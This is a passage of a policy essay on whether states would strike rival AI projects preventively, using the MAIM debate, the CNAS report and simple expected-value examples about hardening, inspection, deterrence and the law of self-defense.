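Other objections apply to any preventive attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim can deter the sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Under the rule for limited strikes, the expected harm from retaliation could easily exceed the value of the delay.

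Hendrycks and Khoja mention the same American position for a different purpose, to show that deterrence can work without precise red lines, meaning announced limits. They observe that no rival seems eager to find out exactly which cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. The example supports their point. It also suggests that rivals have so far been too cautious to try one of the attacks on MAIM's ladder, an attack on the power supply of an American data center.

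A government may also be unwilling to attack because bombing data centers would seem outrageous while training AI models seems normal. Wildeford and Delaney, and separately Abecassis, doubted that governments would see far enough ahead to take such drastic measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on it. They add that opinion can change, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their reply is convincing for the lower steps of the escalation ladder, which resemble what governments already do, but a president who has approved espionage for years may still refuse to bomb another nuclear power.

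Governments may also see no need to attack. Wildeford and Delaney expected that AI might advance without a sudden jump and that China could steal the leader's models, so no country would get far ahead. A defender of the paper replied in the comments that the gap in capability matters more than the gap in time, because a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI began improving itself quickly. The defender also counted theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap. Theft does serve the same purpose as a strike, but it is better understood as an alternative to attacking, because the victim keeps its model and loses no time.

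### How much a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold objected that states can't observe one another's AI well and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made a related argument in an essay that Mazarr quotes. They argued that since nobody would know when the critical moment had arrived, each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

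Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that without MAIM, frightened states would still attack, with less communication beforehand. They are right that the fear exists whether or not anyone publishes a doctrine, but a doctrine can make it worse. If a government knows that a visible recursion will bring sabotage, it has a reason to hide the recursion. Its rival then has weaker evidence and more reason to attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro found the same problem with secret weapons programs.

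The term "hair trigger" describes exposed nuclear forces better than AI projects, since two states watching each other's AI could take another week to check without losing their weapons. The danger Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe is closer to the one in Bas and Coe's model, in which a state attacks a program that was less advanced than the state feared.

There is also no obvious point at which to act. Wildeford and Delaney compare the problem to salami slicing, because a state could approach superintelligence through steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a line, and propose the recursion instead, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. Delaney thinks even this is fuzzy, since companies automate research gradually, and a government that waited for the last human researcher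 to leave would act too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments can clarify a vague line in talks, much as courts give meaning to a word like "reasonable", though courts can do this over many cases without a wrong decision starting a war.

### Whether losing the project is a punishment

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that a state threatened with sabotage may have little reason to stop. It loses its project whether it halts or its rival attacks, so it may as well continue and hope that no attack comes. This objection doesn't assume that MAIM has to work like MAD. By dropping retaliation, MAIM gave up the threat of a loss beyond the project itself, which could have given the state a reason to halt.

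A example with invented numbers shows how serious the problem is. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, that the project costs 10, and that stopping is worth 0. If *m* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the government expects 100(1 − *m*) − 10 from continuing, so continuing is worthwhile if *m* is below 90 percent. If the attacker also inflicted a punishment that the government counted as a loss of 1,000, as in nuclear retaliation, an *m* of just over 8 percent would be enough to deter it. If sabotage were the only threat and the government had already spent the 10, continuing would be worthwhile with any chance of success.

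Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't have to stop a rival's project to be useful. States could push one another toward safer methods by tying the threat to the most dangerous ones. A rival that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal of every demand would reveal its intentions.

Suppose the government could instead pursue a slower kind of AI that its rivals would tolerate, worth 60 at the same cost of 10. It would expect 50 from the slower project, so a recursion would be the better choice only if the chance of sabotage was below 40 percent. Persuading a government to change its methods therefore takes a much weaker threat than persuading it to give up. Stopping might also be worth more than 0, because Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American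 AI. If a joint halt was worth 30 to the government, a 60 percent chance of sabotage would be enough to make it agree.

A preventive threat can also encourage a government to hurry. Mazarr notes that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack. The government in the example would then have a reason to speed up, since finishing early would lower *m*. The burden of protection that Hendrycks and Khoja describe in their reply works against this, because a project that has to defend itself at every step is slower. Which effect is stronger depends on how near the project is to completion. A government that expects to finish next month would probably hurry, but a project two years from completion could still be slowed.

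### Delaney's three premises

Delaney separated two claims that readers of the original proposal had confused. One is a prediction that threats and sabotage will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The other is a recommendation that people should want this. The 25 percent estimate is for the prediction. It is the product of a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that its attacks would then cause the six-month delay, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down.

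Delaney's premises closely follow the logic of prevention. They concern an expected shift in power, the chance of a useful delay, and the response to an attack. Delaney doesn't assume that China's attack would disarm the United States. He thinks China might hold back mainly because the United States could escalate.

Each premise has difficulties. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so an American breakthrough might take China by surprise. Delaney replies that Chinese spies would probably notice rapid progress, though he thinks its consequences would be harder to predict. On the second premise, Delaney doubts, as Patell and Guest do, that the United States would keep a promise of restraint once no one could put pressure on it. He suggests one unusual possibility, building the promise into the AI. The system would refuse to help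 overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. This would address Fearon's commitment problem directly, but China would need to be able to verify that the rule was there and would hold.

The third premise is doubtful because American leaders might think China was bluffing, or might see giving in as weakness. Delaney answers that China could show it was serious by escalating gradually, and that the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world with AI.

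The 25 percent leaves out the most dangerous outcome, in which a Chinese attack succeeds and the United States does not back down. Delaney's first two estimates imply a 42 percent chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and in 40 percent of those cases the United States does not back down. By these numbers, the most dangerous outcome has about a 17 percent chance, which makes it two thirds as likely as the result MAIM is supposed to produce. The 17 percent is rough because, as Delaney notes, China would be less likely to attack if it expected defiance. Anyone who cites the 25 percent as the chance that MAIM works should still cite the 17 percent too.

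Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree about the separate question of whether the result would be good. Someone who believes that nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some bombing to get one, but someone who thinks MAIM is too likely to cause a nuclear war, given how bad that war would be, would not.

### What the CNAS report recommends

Most of this debate is about a possible Chinese attack on a leading American project. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the report behind that September's headlines, also considers the reverse. Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, wrote it, and CNAS published it on August 27. One of its nine recommendations for American policymakers is to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might step in to keep China from building AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels with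 China, track the resources that go into AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

Stokes discusses military strikes in the body of the report but not in its executive summary. They are among several diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures whose feasibility he wants the government to study. The strikes he discusses include preventive strikes before China has AGI and strikes on the data centers that would run a finished system. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes rated strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war.

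Stokes takes no position on whether or when AGI will arrive, and asks what would follow if it were close. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, nevertheless wrote that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, and ridiculed it as a plan to bomb the competition. Stokes did raise the possibility of strikes. At an event in September, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He was asking the government to prepare for a decision, which goes beyond an academic exercise but stops short of recommending an attack.

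The report's logic is preventive. Stokes describes the United States as a possible "laggard state" that might sabotage the leader's AGI, and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", as Wilkins quotes him. An attacker that expected to disarm China would not need this reassurance about retaliation. Bombing a finished system would normally also be preventive, because China would have the capability but might not plan to attack.

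Stokes also gives reasons to doubt that such a strike would be worth the risk. In work published by CNAS, he argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to find uses for it that worked and were cheaper than the alternatives. If that takes years, the United States would have other ways to respond. He adds that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, so American officials would struggle to tell when to intervene.

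William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it reckless to attack data centers because of how China "might or might not" use them in the future. Supporters of a strike could reply that waiting for certainty may mean waiting until China is too strong to stop. Governments have had the same argument about other preventive attacks, and the answer depends on how much they trust their predictions.

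## Which claims about stability change when the two are separated

Supporters and critics of strikes on AI projects both rely on claims about what keeps a rivalry stable. Strategists first made most of these claims about nuclear weapons, when the danger was that one side would disarm the other. If an attacker only wants to delay a rival's AI, some of the claims fail and others need a different argument.

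### "Mutual vulnerability stabilizes"

In nuclear theory, mutual vulnerability is stabilizing when cities are exposed and weapons are protected. Data centers don't house people, and no nuclear power is known to need them to retaliate, so the theory doesn't predict what happens when two countries leave them undefended.

Fear of losing its own data centers might keep a country from attacking its rival's, but this works better between equals than between a leader and a country far behind. Suppose a government values delaying its rival's AI at 60 and expects to lose its own data centers in return. If it values those data centers at 80, it does better not to attack. If it is so far behind that it values them at only 25, the exchange leaves it 35 better off. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller compares such an exchange to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. The threat therefore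 does least to restrain the trailing country, which may have the most reason to attack. Mueller concludes that a threat of retaliation would probably have to go beyond the attacker's AI.

Vulnerable data centers could also serve as collateral for a promise. Suppose a leading country promises not to use its AI to extort concessions, which would be worth 30 to it. Its data centers are worth 50 to it, and its rival has an 80 percent chance of destroying them if the leader breaks the promise. Cheating would then gain the leader 30 but lose it an expected 40, so it keeps its word. This would ease the commitment problem behind preventive attacks, a problem mutual assured destruction was never meant to solve.

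The collateral may not last, because the leader could move its work to hidden sites or use its AI to defend them. Mueller also doubts that the United States could make its AI vulnerable enough on purpose, since it has many duplicate facilities, most of them privately owned. Nuclear vulnerability was easier to maintain because missile defense was so difficult that neither superpower had to choose to be vulnerable, and because a few warheads could do enormous damage.

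Hendrycks and Khoja still want to keep rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other", and expect this to weaken any bid for dominance. Mazarr's alternative of protected projects and assured retaliation is closer to what kept the Cold War stable. But it removes the vulnerability that serves as collateral, so a rival that fears what the leader will do later would need some other reason to trust the leader.

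### "Hardening data centers destabilizes"

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defenses against each other's missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare hardened data centers to such defenses. A country that shields its data centers from sabotage may appear to be preparing a bid for AI dominance. They warn that a rival might sabotage a hardened facility during construction.

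The comparison between hardening data centers and missile defense is weaker than it looks. A nationwide missile defense makes striking first more attractive because it might stop the few enemy missiles that survive the strike. A concrete roof over a data center does not stop missiles aimed at cities, so the rival can retaliate as well as before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also allowed some defenses. It originally let each country protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota. Protecting those missiles helped preserve its ability to retaliate, and hardening a data center would do the same for a country that needed the data center to strike back.

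Any danger from hardening must therefore come mostly from the preventive motive. Suppose that an attacker values delaying a rival's AI at 100 and expects to lose 50 from the response, and that hardening gradually cuts the attack's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2.

| Progress of the hardening | Chance of success | Value of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | 0.8 | +30 |
| One third done | 0.6 | +10 |
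| Half done | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two thirds done | 0.4 | −10 |
| Finished | 0.2 | −30 |

Hardening AI compute deters a strike once the work is finished. Until then, it gives the attacker a reason to strike soon, because a strike that is worthwhile today won't be worthwhile once the work is half done.

That deadline can make a government strike when it would otherwise have waited. Suppose now that the delay is worth 100 only if the rival's project is dangerous. The government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it is, and will know for certain in a year. Striking today is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 − 50, or 6. If the rival isn't hardening anything, the government does better to wait and strike only if the project proves dangerous, which is worth 0.7 × (0.8 × 100 − 50), or 21. But if the rival will finish hardening within the year, waiting is worth nothing, because by then even a dangerous project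 will be too well protected to attack. The government then does better to strike today, despite a 30 percent chance that the project is harmless.

A country could shorten this window by starting with the protection that takes the least time. It can store copies of its weights elsewhere in a day, but an underground data center may take years to build. It could also threaten a harsher response to any strike during construction. In the example, no strike would be worthwhile at any stage if the attacker expected to lose more than 80 from the response. Starting early also helps, because a strike on data centers does little to delay a model that is still years away.

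Hardening has another drawback, which remains after the work is finished. If the rival's chance of destroying the leader's data centers falls to 20 percent, the leader in the collateral example gains 30 by breaking its promise and expects to lose only 10. The rival is then less able to attack and has more to fear. Mueller acknowledges this conflict, writing that a country can't maximize both the protection that deters attack and the vulnerability that reassures rivals. If the rival then gave up on limited strikes and prepared for a full war, hardening would have made a small attack less likely and a large one more likely.

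Mueller nevertheless favors protection because most ways of protecting an AI project add little offensive power that could frighten a rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this view into a strategy for the United States. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster and keep its options open however the race goes, and their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it.

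The two parts of the Rideout strategy discourage preventive strikes by different countries. Resilience makes an attack on American AI less likely to succeed. Countering an adversary's new weapons gives the United States less to fear from that adversary's AI, and so less reason to bomb it. If such preparations cut the value of a delay from 100 to 60, a strike on an unprotected data center would be worth 0.8 × 60 − 50, or −2. A country can therefore remove its own reason to attack by preparing for its rival's success, even if the rival's defenses don't change.

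The practical objection to hardening is its cost. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centers give off too much heat to be put underground easily. Mueller notes that a country pays for most of its protection in advance, and that an attacker can choose whatever weak point remains. A bunker gives little protection if its power comes from one exposed substation. Hardening can provoke an attack while it is under way, but the argument that completed hardening is destabilizing depends on what rivals think the owner will do once its data centers are safe.

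### "Vulnerable compute creates pressure to launch within minutes"

The claim that vulnerable weapons put pressure on their owner to use them before they are destroyed comes from the case of missile silos. By the time radar and satellites have confirmed an attack, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch the missiles in the silos or risk losing them. A data center doesn't create this pressure because its owner has nothing to launch from it.

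In the minutes after a warning, the useful response is to save the model's weights by copying them to another site. A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, which take about 27 minutes to copy at 10 billion bits a second and less than three minutes at 100 billion. Copying the weights doesn't require a president's approval, and it harms nobody if the alarm is false. A careful developer would already have made a copy before any warning.

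Mueller considers the ability to identify an attacker desirable under any strategy. A government whose data centers have just burned down can safely take a week to find out who did it, and could even announce in advance that it would always investigate before responding. The same promise about exposed missiles would be reckless, because an enemy could destroy them during the investigation.

A government whose compute is attacked may have only minutes to respond if it needs that compute to retaliate, or if it mistakes the strike for a nuclear attack. Otherwise only the attacker has a deadline, because it must strike before its rival finishes the model and copies it.

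The attacker's deadline could shrink to days if AI systems could improve themselves to superintelligence that quickly. A government might not trust its officials to notice and decide in time, so it might hide malicious code in a rival's data center that acts on signs of rapid progress. Mueller mentions automation as the extreme way to make a threat of retaliation believable, citing the strategist Herman Kahn's imaginary doomsday machine. Automated sabotage would bring back the danger of false alarms, since the code could wreck a harmless project before anyone checked. But that danger would come from the attacker's decision to automate, rather than from either side acting to save its weapons.

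### "Transparency reassures"

In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or underground explosions. The Soviets would allow no more than three. That summer the two countries settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) opens with this dispute and draws warnings for AI from arms control. As the title suggests, it is hard for a country to prove that it isn't doing something.

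AI resembles underground testing in this respect. A satellite can photograph a data center and its power lines, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a more powerful model. To find out, a rival would have to send inspectors or spies inside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM assumes.

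In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look alike and many industries depend on it. Inspectors who examine a leading AI company's algorithms and training data might learn valuable commercial secrets and find weaknesses in military systems that use the same technology, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the country's army. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject an AI agency modeled on the IAEA.

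Hendrycks and colleagues hope to reduce this problem. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over its members' territory, as a model for openness between rivals. They also suggest having an AI system inspect a project and report only whether it breaks the agreed limits, so that a government could check compliance without seeing the code. But both countries would have to trust the inspecting system and make sure nobody had tampered with it, and its owner would have to connect it to every machine that mattered.

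Vaynman and Volpe would instead make military AI easier to recognize, for instance by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. They point out that long-range missiles and space rockets were once deployed in similar ways, but by the 1970s observers could tell them apart because the missiles were in underground silos and the rockets still stood above ground. Distinct hardware might help governments limit AI weapons, but it would do less to ease the fear behind a preventive strike, because a rival that fears a general-purpose superintelligence will not be reassured to learn that it runs on civilian hardware.

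Even a perfect inspection may not make an attack less likely. In the hardening example, the attacker loses 50 by striking an unprotected data center and gains an expected benefit of 80 if the project is dangerous. If it has to decide now, it will strike when it thinks the chance of danger is above 62.5 percent.

| What the attacker believes beforehand | Without an inspection | After a perfect inspection |
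|---|---|---|
| 70 percent chance that the project is dangerous | It strikes | It strikes in 70 percent of cases |
| 30 percent chance that the project is dangerous | It does not strike | It strikes in 30 percent of cases |

The inspection prevents some attacks by a suspicious government, but it can cause attacks by one that would otherwise have given its rival the benefit of the doubt. This assumes the inspection comes as a surprise. If the two countries agree on inspections before either starts a dangerous project, each may decide not to start because it knows its rival would find out, as in Debs and Monteiro's model.

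Openness can also help an attacker find its targets. If an inspection revealed where a country kept its spare chips and raised a strike's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, the value of the strike in the hardening example would rise from 0 to +30. Mazarr recommends both transparency and concealment, which can be compatible if a government is open about its intentions and what its AI can do, but hides where it keeps its backups. The government would still find it difficult to prove that none of the secret sites was running a dangerous project.

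Kreps goes further and suggests that a faster race could be safer if it were also more transparent, because it would shorten the period in which governments have to guess. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, argues that speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, but a racing government has more secrets to protect. If openness doesn't keep up with the technology, a faster race leaves less time to correct a wrong guess.

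### "A secure second strike prevents such attacks"

Nuclear weapons don't always deter attacks on the countries that have them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when Israel probably had nuclear weapons. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Ukraine set fire to Yandex's data centers despite Russia's nuclear-armed submarines. Each attacker apparently thought its enemy would not use nuclear weapons in response to an attack of that size.

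Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation can cancel the gain from a strike. In the hardening example, a strike on an unprotected data center was worth 30 to the attacker. If nuclear retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000, a 3 percent chance of it is an expected loss of 30.

However, the attacker can choose a smaller or quieter attack. Suppose a cyberattack has only a 40 percent chance of causing the same delay, but the expected loss from an ordinary response is 10 and the chance of a nuclear reply is one in a thousand. Its value is 40 − 10 − 1, or 29, almost the same as that of a missile strike with no risk of nuclear retaliation. Mueller expects that attacks below some level would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, though neither side may know that level in advance. A secure second strike may therefore do more to change how a country attacks than to stop it from attacking.

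The victim's submarines also don't reduce the attacker's fear of falling behind, but the attacker's own submarines may. If the attacker fears that AI will one day let its rival disarm it, having a force it trusts to survive removes that reason to bomb data centers. A leading AI power might therefore be safer if its rival's submarines were hard to find, much as Schelling thought the United States should welcome well-hidden Soviet submarines.

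Fearon believes that secure nuclear forces would remove even more of the motive for extreme measures to keep another country from getting AGI first. A nuclear power can answer threats to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war, so a rival with AGI could neither conquer it nor demand very much from it. Delaney, by contrast, thinks China would probably expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. They disagree partly about what power means. Nuclear-armed submarines can protect a country's territory but not its export markets, and it is hard to see how they would help a government whose citizens were turning against it under the influence of foreign AI.

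### Calling prevention "preemption"

What a government calls its strike can affect whether other countries accept the strike as lawful. The United Nations Charter generally forbids the use of force but preserves a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before the attack begins. Those who accept earlier action usually require the attack to be imminent. They often cite Daniel Webster's 1841 protest against a British raid on the steamer Caroline. Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

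Mueller's cautious statement that preemptive war "may be legal" reflects this dispute. A government that calls a preventive strike "preemptive" claims a justification that international law allows, at most, for defense against an imminent attack.

The best-known precedent is President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002. It accepted that lawyers had traditionally required an imminent threat to justify striking first, usually one visible in the movement of armies, navies or air forces. But it argued that terrorists and states seeking weapons of mass destruction gave no such warning, so the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat". It said the United States would act preemptively if necessary, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack."

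Preemption is hard to distinguish from prevention when the time and place of the expected attack are unknown. When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, its formal legal case rested mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, had advised his government that international law did not recognize a right to preemptive force beyond a proportionate response to an imminent attack. The 2002 US National Security Strategy changed how governments talk more than it changed the law. In 2022 President Putin described Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a preemptive response to aggression, though Ukraine had not been about to attack Russia.

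A strike on an AI project would have trouble meeting even a generous legal test for self-defense. Some lawyers would let a state act in the last feasible window for defending itself, but only against an adversary clearly committed to an armed attack. A training run that was about to finish might seem to meet the first condition, but training a model is not evidence of the second. Hendrycks and Khoja, who regard sabotage of a bid for dominance as self-defense, expect norms to shift toward their view. Such a norm would give China as much right to bomb an American project as it gave the United States to bomb a Chinese one.

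The Security Council's reaction to Israel's raid on Osirak suggests how other countries might respond. Israel said it had acted in self-defense, but in June 1981 the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. The condemnation had little practical effect on Israel, so the law may not stop a determined attacker. It can still affect what follows, because the victim has the right to use force in return and ask its allies to help only if the strike was an unlawful armed attack rather than lawful self-defense. An attacker that believes it is acting in self-defense may therefore underestimate how many countries it will have to face.

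### Matching remedies to problems

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into three approaches: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward". In terms of the hardening example, protection lowers the attacker's chance of success, and a threat increases the harm the attacker expects from the response. Reassurance makes delaying the rival's AI less valuable, because the attacker has less to fear from it. Rewards give the attacker something to lose by attacking.

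The first approach can extend to attacking the rival's weapons, which could start the war the government was trying to avoid. Threats cost less in advance than bunkers, but the rival has to believe them. Mueller notes that an explicit red line can make a threat more credible, but the rival also learns from it how far it can safely go, and American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out several such threats in the past decade.

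Rewards could include joint AI development or an exchange of technology. Suppose a trailing country receives benefits worth 35 from such an arrangement and would lose them by attacking. Its total losses from a strike would rise from 50 to 85, so the strike wouldn't be worthwhile even if the data center had no protection. Unlike hardening, offering rewards doesn't give the trailing country a reason to attack before the arrangement is complete. But sharing technology may strengthen the rival, and either side can withdraw. Mueller thinks rewards work best if they continue as long as the other side behaves well. He also warns that a country's reputation changes slowly, and that rivals pay more attention to what it does than to what it promises.

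A government can waste much effort on the wrong remedy. A promise to share the benefits of AI won't help a president who has ten minutes to decide whether a missile warning is real, and a country that fears economic decline will still fear it even with well-hidden submarines. Mueller points out that China may prefer to let the United States build AGI first and then copy it. In that case, better protection against theft would matter more than a threat to retaliate for bombing.

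| Problem | Remedy | What it changes | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis instability | Forces that can survive an attack | A government loses little by waiting | They leave the fear of long-term decline |
| Crisis instability | Reliable warning and time to check it | Fewer attacks start by mistake | Warning is of little use if the forces can't survive the delay |
| Crisis instability | Separating nuclear forces from plans to strike compute | The victim is less likely to mistake the strike for a nuclear attack | The rival may not believe that they are separate |
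| Prevention | Credible limits on the most dangerous AI projects | The expected shift in power becomes smaller or slower | Countries may not agree on what is dangerous |
| Prevention | Verification | A rival can check that the limits hold | Inspections may reveal secrets and targets |
| Prevention | Reassurance about how a country will use its AI | The rival has less to fear from falling behind | A stronger country may break its promises |
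| Prevention | Shared benefits | The rival has more to lose by attacking | Sharing may strengthen the rival, and either side can stop |
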